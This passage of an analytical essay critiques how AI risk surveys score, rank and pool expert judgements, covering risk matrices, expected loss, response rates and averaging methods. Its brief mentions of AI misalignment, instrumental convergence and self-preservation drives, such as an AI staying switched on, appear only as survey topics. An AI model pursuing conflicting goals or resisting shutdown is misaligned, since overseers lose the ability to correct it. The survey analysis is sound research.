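The same judgments about the two harms produce opposite rankings depending on whether 5 or 1 is the worst score. When 5 is worst, a higher product means a more serious harm, so the unlikely harm ranks first. When 1 is worst, a lower product means a more serious harm, so the almost certain harm ranks first.

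Adding the scores instead of multiplying them avoids this reversal. It also gives roughly the right order if each step on either scale multiplies the likelihood or severity by the same factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The financial thresholds in the MIT Delphi's severity rubric mostly rise a hundredfold per level. To match them, the likelihood categories would have to fall from 100% to 1% to 0.01%, much more steeply than on any scale the main surveys use.

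The MIT Delphi's mean severity partly avoids the problem of multiplying ordinal scores. It multiplies actual probabilities by severity scores from 1 to 5, so only the severity scores are ordinal.

Hubbard and Evans (2010), in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment*, object to all the common ways of turning judgements about risk into scores. Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises Hubbard's earlier argument that people understand the labels differently, the scores add errors of their own, and organisations rarely check whether the scores predict anything. The post makes an exception for simple scoring models, which can beat intuition if somebody has tested their predictions against reality. Nobody can yet test scores from surveys of AI catastrophes this way, because there have been no AI catastrophes.

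### What a risk matrix gets wrong

A risk matrix combines likelihood and severity without multiplying them. An analyst finds the row for the harm's likelihood and the column for its severity, then reads the priority, usually green, yellow or red, from the cell where they meet. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compared these priorities with the expected losses they are supposed to represent.

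He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. The simplest matrix, with two rows and two columns, shows why. It rates a harm "high" if both likelihood and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. Only a comparison between "high" and "low" is certain to be right. If harms are equally likely to fall in any of the four cells, just one pair in eight has one "high" and one "low".

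Cox's best-known result is that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. This can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse harms tend to be the less likely ones. Suppose the dividing lines are a 50% chance and a $50 billion loss, and every harm's chance is 75% minus one percentage point for each billion dollars of damage. Three such harms would be:

| Harm | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
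|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of losing $5 billion | Medium | $3.5 billion |
| 40% chance of losing $35 billion | Low | $14 billion |
| 5% chance of losing $70 billion | Medium | $3.5 billion |

Under this rule, every "medium" harm has an expected loss of at most $12.5 billion, and every "low" harm has an expected loss of at least that much. The matrix therefore puts "medium" and "low" harms in the wrong order every time, whereas ordering them at random would be right half the time.

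This example depends on a nearly perfect trade-off between likelihood and severity. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but every infection the matrix rated "medium" still had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated "low". The matrix made mistakes only after they added four hypothetical infections, taken from a curve fitted to the data. It rated two of these "medium" although their calculated risk was much lower than that of a real virus rated "low".

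A negative correlation therefore makes Cox's reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. The real data did show range compression, another problem Cox described. The largest risk in the "low" category was about 1,000 times the smallest risk in that category.

The likelihood and severity of AI harms are probably negatively correlated too, since lists of these harms run from everyday fraud to human extinction. It is unknown whether the correlation is strong enough to make a risk matrix worse than chance.

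#### Why an unlikely catastrophe comes out green

Cox also worked out which ways of colouring a matrix are consistent. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions. Every red harm must have a higher expected loss than every green one. A harm that gradually becomes both more likely and more severe must pass through another colour between green and red. Cells that cover similar expected losses should have the same colour, at least when that colour is red or green.

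Only one three-colour pattern meets these conditions in a three-by-three matrix. The lowest row and the lowest column are green, the cell for the most likely and most severe harms is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

This means that any harm in the lowest likelihood category is green, however severe it would be. That category includes chances close to zero, so each of its cells contains some harms with almost no expected loss, which a red cell can't contain. But if the category is "under 10%", a 9% chance of human extinction is also green.

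The proof assumes that severity has a maximum. On a scale with an open-ended top level, the cell for unlikely catastrophes could contain almost any expected loss, so no colour would describe it well. In an example from Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, the top category is "above $20 million", so a $20 million accident gets the same score as one costing $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo oil spill. They also found that most of the matrices they reviewed had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

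### The case for keeping matrices

Vatanpour and colleagues argue against abandoning matrices because building one can start a useful discussion among staff about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, as long as the results "inform, but not drive" decisions. The discussion can be useful even if the matrix gives some risks the wrong colour. Someone who puts "AI-assisted attack on the grid" in the top row has to explain why, and a colleague may know of a safeguard that makes the attack less likely.

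A matrix can also rank two harms without numerical estimates when one is both more likely and more severe, because that harm has the higher expected loss. Ranking is harder when one harm is more likely and the other is more severe, which is when people most want help.

Critics disagree about whether a better design could fix risk matrices. Thomas's master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), concludes that the flaws are inherent in their structure. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), by Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, tries to repair them by proposing a consistent way to derive warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of an event's severity. This suits weather warnings because forecasters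 soon learn what happened and can check how well the warnings did.

Cox found hardly any research that rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. A fair test would compare the decisions an organisation made with a matrix to those it would have made without one, which might have rested on someone's hunch.

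Even a perfect ranking of risks doesn't determine what to fund first. Suppose one harm has an expected loss of $20 billion that nobody knows how to reduce, and another has an expected loss of $2 billion that a $10 million programme would halve. The money is better spent on the second. Cox makes this point about matrices, but it also applies to rankings by expected loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures would work or how much those measures would cost, so their priorities reflect how dangerous each risk seems to experts.

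### Expected loss across many outcomes

The third method uses the full range of possible damage. If a harm could have several outcomes, with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and losses $d_1, d_2, \dots$, its expected loss is

$$\text{expected loss} = p_1 d_1 + p_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The MIT Delphi supplies a probability for each level of harm but not a single loss, so an analyst has to choose one. The table uses an illustrative set of answers from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page that presents the study's results. The losses are assumptions, chosen from within the rubric's financial ranges:

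| Level | Probability | Assumed loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 20% | $1,000 | $200 |
| Minor | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Substantial | 30% | $10 million | $3 million |
| Severe | 15% | $1 billion | $150 million |
| Catastrophic | 5% | $1 trillion | $50 billion |

The catastrophic level accounts for 99.7% of the expected loss, although it has 5% of the probability. If experts moved all 15 points from "severe" to "negligible", the expected loss would fall by 0.3%. If they moved one point from "catastrophic" to "negligible", it would fall by 20%.

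The result also depends heavily on the loss assumed for a catastrophe. The rubric's top level covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. The same expert answers give an expected loss of about $5 billion if a catastrophe is assumed to cost $100 billion, and about $500 billion if it is assumed to cost $10 trillion.

If every catastrophe did the same amount of damage, ranking the MIT risks by expected loss would be almost the same as ranking them by their chance of catastrophe, and the published order would change. False information is fifth by mean severity and has a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, isn't in the top five by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have been about 17% before mitigation. Misalignment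 would therefore rank above false information by expected loss.

Catastrophes differ in size. A misaligned AI might threaten everyone alive, while false information might barely count as a catastrophe. The MIT data can't show how much this difference matters, because experts used the same severity level for both.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

Surveys that ask for likelihood and severity separately face another problem when they combine answers from several people. An analyst can calculate each respondent's expected loss and average the results, or average the likelihoods and severities first and then multiply. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose two researchers judge the same harm:

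| | Chance | Damage if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Second researcher | 50% | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| Average | 30% | $300 billion | $130 billion |

The average of the two expected losses is $130 billion, but multiplying the average chance by the average damage gives only $90 billion. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether people who give a higher probability also expect more damage:

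$$\text{average of products} = \text{product of averages} + \text{covariance}$$

To calculate the covariance, we multiply each researcher's difference from the average chance by their difference from the average damage, then average the results. The first researcher is 20 percentage points below the average chance and $200 billion below the average damage, which gives $40 billion. The second is equally far above both averages, which also gives $40 billion. The covariance is therefore $40 billion, and 90 + 40 = 130.

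Now suppose the researchers swap their estimates of the damage. The first sees a 10% chance of losing $500 billion and the second a 50% chance of losing $100 billion, so both expect a loss of $50 billion. The average chance and average damage are the same as before, and their product is still $90 billion, but the covariance is now −$40 billion.

A report that published only the averages would look identical in both cases, so it could rank harms in the wrong order. If everyone agreed that another harm had an expected loss of $100 billion, multiplying the averages would rank that harm above this one in both cases. Averaging each person's expected loss would rank it below this one in the first case and above it in the second. Averaging individual expected losses is safer because it keeps each person's likelihood and severity estimates together.

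The same problem can arise within one person's beliefs. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticise a formula that multiplies the threat of an attack, the target's vulnerability and the consequences, because it leaves out correlations among the three, which can reverse its rankings.

AI capability could create such a correlation. Someone might think there is an even chance that AI will be very capable in ten years. If it is, they see a 40% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, and if it isn't, a 10% chance of one that does $20 billion.

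Their expected loss is $41 billion. Multiplying the average chance (25%) by the average damage ($110 billion) gives only $27.5 billion, because attacks are more likely in the scenario where they also do more damage. A survey can avoid this error by asking for the average damage given that an attack happens, which here is $164 billion. Multiplying that by 25% gives the correct $41 billion.

The MIT Delphi's format avoids both versions of the problem, as long as each level means the same loss to every expert. An analyst can then average the experts' probabilities for each level and calculate the expected loss from those averages. The result is the same as calculating each expert's expected loss and then averaging.

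### The MIT scatterplot

MIT FutureTech also plots all 24 risks on a chart with "expected severity" on the horizontal axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the vertical. The chart looks like a risk matrix without the grid. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* describes points further up and to the right as "both more severe and more likely", which suggests the study measured the two separately.

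Both axes are calculated from the same 100 points, which experts divide among five severity levels. Expected severity, or mean severity, is the average level weighted by probability, and the likelihood of significant harm is the total probability of the top three levels. In MIT FutureTech's example, experts give the five levels 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from least to most severe, so expected severity is 2.55 and the likelihood of significant harm is 50%.

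Expected severity can also be written as

$$1 + P(\text{level 2 or higher}) + P(\text{level 3 or higher}) + P(\text{level 4 or higher}) + P(\text{level 5})$$

In the example, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 2.55. The third term, 0.5, is the likelihood of significant harm, so the horizontal value already includes the vertical one. If experts shift 10 percentage points of probability from "minor" to "substantial", the risk moves up by 10 percentage points and automatically moves right by 0.1.

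This makes some parts of the chart unreachable. A risk can't have an expected severity of 4, for instance, unless its likelihood of significant harm is at least 67%. The dots would therefore tend to rise from left to right even if the likelihood of harms were unrelated to how bad they would be. Multiplying the two axes to get a single risk score would count likelihood twice.

The more serious consequence is that unlikely catastrophes don't look severe. The table compares MIT FutureTech's example with two invented risks:

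| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Expected severity | Likelihood of significant harm | Average level if harm is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Risk with a fatter tail | 35% | 15% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 2.55 | 50% | 3.8 |
| Engineered virus | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1.04 | 1% | 5 |

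The virus would be catastrophic if anyone released it, but it appears in the bottom left corner of the chart, where a reader would expect harms that are both unlikely and mild. The first two risks share the same point, even though one is four times as likely to be catastrophic.

The last column would make a better horizontal axis. It shows how bad a harm would be if it were at least "substantial", so the virus would move to the far right and stay at the bottom. Both axes would still come from the same answers, but a high value on one would no longer automatically raise the other. MIT FutureTech could make this chart from its existing data.

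The page adds that risks in the upper right need "immediate attention". That is a judgement about timing, which neither axis measures. A risk expected in 2029 could have the same position as one already doing harm.

### When expected loss isn't enough

Expected loss depends most on extreme outcomes, which are also the hardest for people to estimate. For example, the public's median probability of extinction from AI was 2% in one answer format and 1 in 30 million in another. With eight billion people alive, the first implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. The same group could therefore rank AI extinction near the top or near the bottom, depending on the answer format.

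Others reject the pure product because they think extinction is worse than the number of deaths suggests. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million people. Losing 80 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but humanity would survive and could rebuild. People who hold this view would want to give extinction extra weight.

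One reply is that this objection applies to counting only deaths, not to multiplying likelihood by severity. An analyst could keep the formula and include the loss of all future generations in the damage. Extinction would then dominate the ranking even more, and a tiny, perhaps badly estimated probability of it could outweigh every other harm on the list.

Another approach is to set a limit on the chance of catastrophe and require action above it, whatever the expected loss. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, though the two frameworks they cite were written for American dams. A limit doesn't rank the harms that exceed it, but people can set one without deciding whether extinction is a thousand or a million times worse than a financial crisis.

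### Why risks can't simply be added up

The chances of catastrophe from individual risks can't be added to get an overall chance, because the sum for the MIT risks would be at least 180%.

The chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest mean severity add up to 89.9%. That would be the chance of at least one catastrophe if no two could happen together. If the less likely ones happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The published averages are compatible with any value in between.

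Overlapping entries cause a different problem from correlated ones, because adding them up counts the same event twice. Suppose a race between developers leads one of them to release an unsafe system, which then causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal. That disaster belongs under both "competitive dynamics" and "AI misalignment".

Saeri and colleagues describe the boundaries between risks inconsistently. They say in their supplement that the list is designed to be mutually exclusive, but in a footnote to the main paper they say its creators assigned each documented risk to the most relevant category without treating the categories as exclusive.

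Correlated risks are separate events that tend to happen together, perhaps because the same advance in AI makes both possible. Adding their expected losses gives the correct total if neither disaster changes how much damage the other does. But the total doesn't show the chance that both will happen. Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of costing $100 billion. The total expected loss is $20 billion whether or not they are correlated, but the chance of losing $200 billion is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together. That difference would matter a great deal to a government that could afford one of these disasters but not both.

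Categories can't be added either. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the International Organization for Standardization's warning that no particular number of "low" risks amounts to a "medium" one. To estimate the total risk, a survey would need to ask experts directly for the chance that at least one of the listed risks causes a catastrophe, and then which risks they expect to occur together.

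## Who answers and how their answers are pooled

Rankings and totals also depend on who gives the ratings. A biologist who posted a paper on using machine learning to sort images of cells could have received the UCL survey, but probably not ESPAI, which covers only authors at leading AI venues. A lawyer who has advised a government on AI for ten years could join the MIT Delphi but would probably have received neither of the other surveys.

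| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey | MIT Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Authors at five AI conferences and one journal | Authors of AI papers posted on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, from January 2020 to February 2024 | People with two years in a relevant AI role or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk |
| How the team reached them | Emails to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details it could find | Emails to 99,516 people, drawn at random from 165,226 | The team's own database, nominations by participants, a public sign-up form and professional networks |
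| Respondents | 2,778 | 4,260 | 272 |

The random draw stopped the UCL team from favouring particular researchers. But fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the respondents still largely selected themselves.

The MIT Delphi left more room for self-selection. Saeri and colleagues could calculate a response rate only for people from their database and those whom participants nominated. They invited 826 of these people, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 experts came through the sign-up form or professional networks instead, and nobody knows how many others saw those invitations but didn't respond. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteered may be more concerned about AI than their peers. The panel also specialises in AI risk, so its answers can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI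 company.

### What the response rates count

O’Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%. Both are correct, but they count different people:

| | UCL respondents | Share of the 99,516 invited | Closest ESPAI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% | 15% (gave at least one answer) |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% | 14% (reached the last question) |
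| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% | – |

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. On comparable counts, ESPAI's response rate was two to three times as high as theirs. AI Impacts compares ESPAI's 15% with their 4%, which makes ESPAI's rate look almost four times as high, because the 15% includes people who answered only one question and the 4% leaves out the excluded surveys.

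ESPAI's higher response rate is unsurprising, since it paid respondents $50 and announced the survey in advance, whereas the UCL team offered no payment and sent two reminders. ESPAI's rate was also good for a large survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

Response rates also depend on whether bounced emails are counted. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) used a list of 35,833 authors, but 6,178 of the emails bounced. The 2,352 respondents were 6.6% of the full list and 7.9% of those whose emails didn't bounce.

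### The argument over who stays silent

Even a survey with a good response rate can leave the views of most people invited unknown. On ESPAI's broad extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the 85% who never answered the survey would have given a probability that high, to 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

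The bias could also be milder. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 47% of respondents who gave that answer would correspond to about 31% of those invited, which is still a large minority.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that the people who respond are unusual. She told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She thinks such surveys attract people with fewer emails to answer, who tend to be junior, and people who are "keen to have their voices heard".

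She also objected that ESPAI leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the invitation list. The omission probably has little effect on the median for extinction. If the survey had added ten ethics researchers for every hundred respondents, and they had all answered 0%, the new median would be the old 45th percentile, which, like the old median, was 5% with the three versions of the question combined. The omission matters more for the concern ratings, where researchers who study bias and discrimination might well have moved biased systems up the ranking.

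#### What ESPAI checked

Critics also point out that AI Impacts gets some of its funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Recipients who share this concern may be more likely to reply if they recognise the sender.

To limit this, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022, Katja Grace had tried some invitations with no logos or affiliations and others with various ones, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about extinction. All the logo combinations had response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

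About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so the questions about extinction can't have driven many of them away. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which is roughly 490 people given the 2,778 respondents. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

AI Impacts could also compare respondents with non-respondents on some characteristics. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as invitees overall, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for the shortage of women would make the results less extreme, and correcting for the shortage of people who studied in Asia would raise the estimated risk.

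Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans put the median chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is the most informative check on whether the result reflects worried people choosing to take part. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, and even if all of them had joined because they were worried, they didn't create the 5% median.

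This check rules out bias from worried specialists replying in disproportionate numbers, but not bias among people who have thought little about the topic. Within that group, a researcher who considers talk of smarter-than-human machines silly might delete an email about "the future of AI progress", while a colleague who finds the topic intriguing replies. AI Impacts would then have only the colleague's answers to examine.

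The median is also a weak test for bias, because so many respondents write exactly 5%. A moderate bias could change the mean, or the share who give at least 10%, without moving the median. Comparing the two groups on the mean and that share would be more revealing.

Grace herself suggests a better test, paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If the larger payment brought in many researchers who would not otherwise have responded, and they gave similar answers, the case for serious bias would be much weaker.

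### Asking people who work on AI safety

Researchers who specialise in AI safety give much higher probabilities than ESPAI's respondents:

| Respondents | Date | Number | What they judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI, broad question) | 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Researchers in AI safety and governance | 2020 | 75 | An existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
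| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The 2026 respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. People who think these threats are negligible are unlikely to make a career of working on them or to be invited. The 59 also include only people who agreed to have their answers published.

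The gap between 25% and 5% reflects differences in the questions and their timing, as well as in who answered. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war, and came more than two years after ESPAI's. Its wording also left room for interpretation. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this wouldn't necessarily make the future bad.

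Even surveys of specialists can produce conflicting results. Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran the 2021 survey, and its median was three times as high as that of the 2020 survey that compared catastrophe scenarios. One would expect the 2020 median to be higher, because that survey used a broader definition that included deliberate misuse of AI.

Answers from Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI account for only part of the difference. At least five of his 44 respondents worked there, and their median answer was 70%, but the median among respondents who named another employer was still 26%. His views were also well known in the field, which may have influenced who replied and what they wrote.

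The answer format may also have lowered the 2020 answers. Bensinger asked respondents to write in a probability, while the 2020 form had them choose from a list of percentages, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. In Schwarz's television study, a list of mostly short times lowered the answers.

### Knowing about AI safety and worrying about it

Safety specialists may be more worried because they understand the arguments better, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Field (2025) looked for a link between knowledge and concern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew eight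 technical concepts, four of them from AI safety, and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents didn't know AI safety concepts such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, like staying switched on. Only 21% knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or knew it only by name.

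Respondents who knew more tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the others.

Only about 23% of respondents, or roughly 26 people, were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% who agreed were about four people. The sample also included up to ten safety researchers, whom Field recruited mainly through a fellowship on AI safety. They strongly rejected the statement. If all ten were among the 26 and none of them agreed, the share among the other 16 would be 25%, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 16.

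Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlations support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, with worry leading people to read about safety.

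The survey included a small experiment on this point. Respondents each read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, then rated the statements again. Their views hardly changed. This result doesn't support the idea that exposure to the arguments makes people worry, though five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

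Some respondents also accepted an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% were familiar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

The level of concern in Field's sample depends on the statement used to measure it. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both, since the figures add up to 120%. Someone can consistently hold both views, thinking that the risks deserve concern but are often exaggerated.

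### High risk and high benefit together

Bao's survey of AI scientists covered benefits as well as risks. Its 2,352 respondents worked at US institutions and were corresponding authors on AI papers published from 2010 to 2020. They answered in March and April 2022 and received no payment. In Bao's analysis, the scientists saw about as much risk in AI as the public did but considerably more benefit.

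An article that Bao and colleagues published in 2025 sorted the scientists and members of the public into five profiles. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
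| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expected AI to do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Asking only whether benefits outweigh risks wouldn't distinguish them from people who expect little of either, because both groups might answer that benefits and risks are balanced. So although 87% of researchers in the UCL survey said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, many of them could still think the risks are high.

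Analysts decide how many profiles to use and what to call them, and a different number would have produced different percentages. The scientists also answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the data don't show how they would answer now.

To look for non-response bias, Bao compared people who replied to the first email with those who replied only after one, two or three reminders, since late respondents might resemble people who never reply. The groups didn't differ significantly in age, gender or job title, though the group that replied after three reminders had more engineers and fewer social scientists than the group that replied to the first email. Bao concluded that there was no overt self-selection. But the comparison included only people who eventually replied, and similar ages and job titles don't guarantee similar opinions about AI.

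### Why the mean is three times the median

The pooled figure depends on whether a survey reports the median or the mean. On ESPAI's broad question, the answers of 1,321 people have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave high answers.

The 47% of respondents who answered 10% or more must have contributed at least 10.9 points of the 16.2% mean, so their own average was at least 23%. It was at most about 34%, since a higher average would push the overall mean above 16.2% even if everyone else had answered zero. A large minority therefore put the risk at several times the typical answer.

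A third way of pooling works with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or $0.1/0.9$. The analyst converts every answer to odds, multiplies them together and takes the root that matches the number of answers:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \sqrt[n]{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}}$$

Converting the result back into a probability gives the pooled answer. This method, the geometric mean of odds, treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as important, whereas the ordinary mean almost ignores it. Five invented answers show how the three methods react when one person changes their mind:

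| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.4% | 5.4% |
| 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 99% | 5% | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 0% |

In the last row, a single answer of 0% overrides all the others. Adamczewski ran into this problem with ESPAI's forecasts of AI progress, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. An analyst can avoid it by making these answers less extreme, such as by changing 0% to 0.1%, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement value.

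The median suits a claim about the typical researcher. The mean suits a calculation of expected loss because it gives full weight to high estimates, but these include any answer of 50% that meant "I don't know". Publishing both, along with the share of respondents above a few thresholds, keeps readers from treating either figure as a full summary of the answers.

#### How pooling changes a forecast

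The original ESPAI analysis averaged respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski reanalyzed the data using the median instead and showed that this choice affects the forecast dates.

Most respondents thought it very unlikely that machines could do every occupation by 2040, but a few thought it likely, which pulled the mean above the median. Most thought it nearly certain by 2500, but a minority still doubted it, which pulled the mean below the median. A forecast based on medians therefore starts rising later than one based on means and approaches certainty earlier.

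| Pooled forecast | 20% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original analysis (mean) | 2031 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original analysis (mean) | 2051 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski (median) | 2048 | 2103 |

By using the median, Adamczewski turned a forecast that stretched over centuries into one that spans 55 years, from the same answers. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, but that can't explain why his 80% date is earlier than both of the original ones, because averaging two forecasts can only produce a date between them. His different method of fitting curves hardly changed the results.

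He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. He picked it because it gives the same result whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

For 2080 and 2100, respondents formed two large clusters, one giving full automation of labor almost no chance and the other treating it as almost certain. Both methods hide this split, which is the main result for those years. If half of a group answers 0% and half answers 100%, for example, the mean is 50%, even though nobody gave that answer.

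#### What an interval leaves out

Adamczewski replaced the usual confidence interval with a band that contains the middle half of individual forecasts. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance.

The intervals in ESPAI and the MIT Delphi are much narrower because they describe uncertainty about the average. Analysts often calculate this kind of interval by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a sample of the same size from the survey answers, allowing repeats, and calculate its mean. They do this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

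For dangerous capabilities, the MIT Delphi's mean chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with an interval of 16.9–26.4%. The interval shows the uncertainty in the mean, not the range in which most experts' answers fell. If all 120 experts in this area gave a rating, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below 0%, a standard deviation larger than the mean requires many answers near zero and some far above 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

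With four times as many experts, the interval would be about half as wide, but the experts would disagree just as much. The interval also does not account for people who never responded or for the effect of wording the question differently. In ESPAI's framing experiment, two groups given different wordings produced forecasts 17 years apart, and an interval calculated within either group would not have shown that gap.

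### Three rounds of the MIT Delphi

A Delphi study is meant to improve the answers before they are pooled. In September 2025 the MIT experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. In November they did this again with the October results. The feedback for severity included an AI-written summary above the comments.

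Letting experts see each other's ratings and reasons before they rate again can remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition, and it can bring a good argument to people who hadn't thought of it. Anonymity also keeps experts from giving extra weight to a famous name. But experts could still see the majority view and move towards it without being persuaded. The form also made it easy for experts not to change their ratings, because it filled in their earlier answers. Comparing the first and last ratings with the written reasons would help to show whether experts had learned something, followed the majority or just left the filled-in answers alone.

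Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Losing the other 58 matters if they held different views. An expert who thought the risks were exaggerated might have been less willing to spend a third month rating them. A simple test is to compare the first-round ratings of those who stayed with those of the experts who left.

#### When experts count as agreeing

Saeri and colleagues set a threshold for consensus on two subjects, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Experts rated both from 1 to 5. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median. The paper's methods section adds that more than 60% had to be exactly on the median, the supplement puts this at more than 50%, and the captions of the charts mention only the 90% condition. Two invented sets of 100 ratings show why the version matters:

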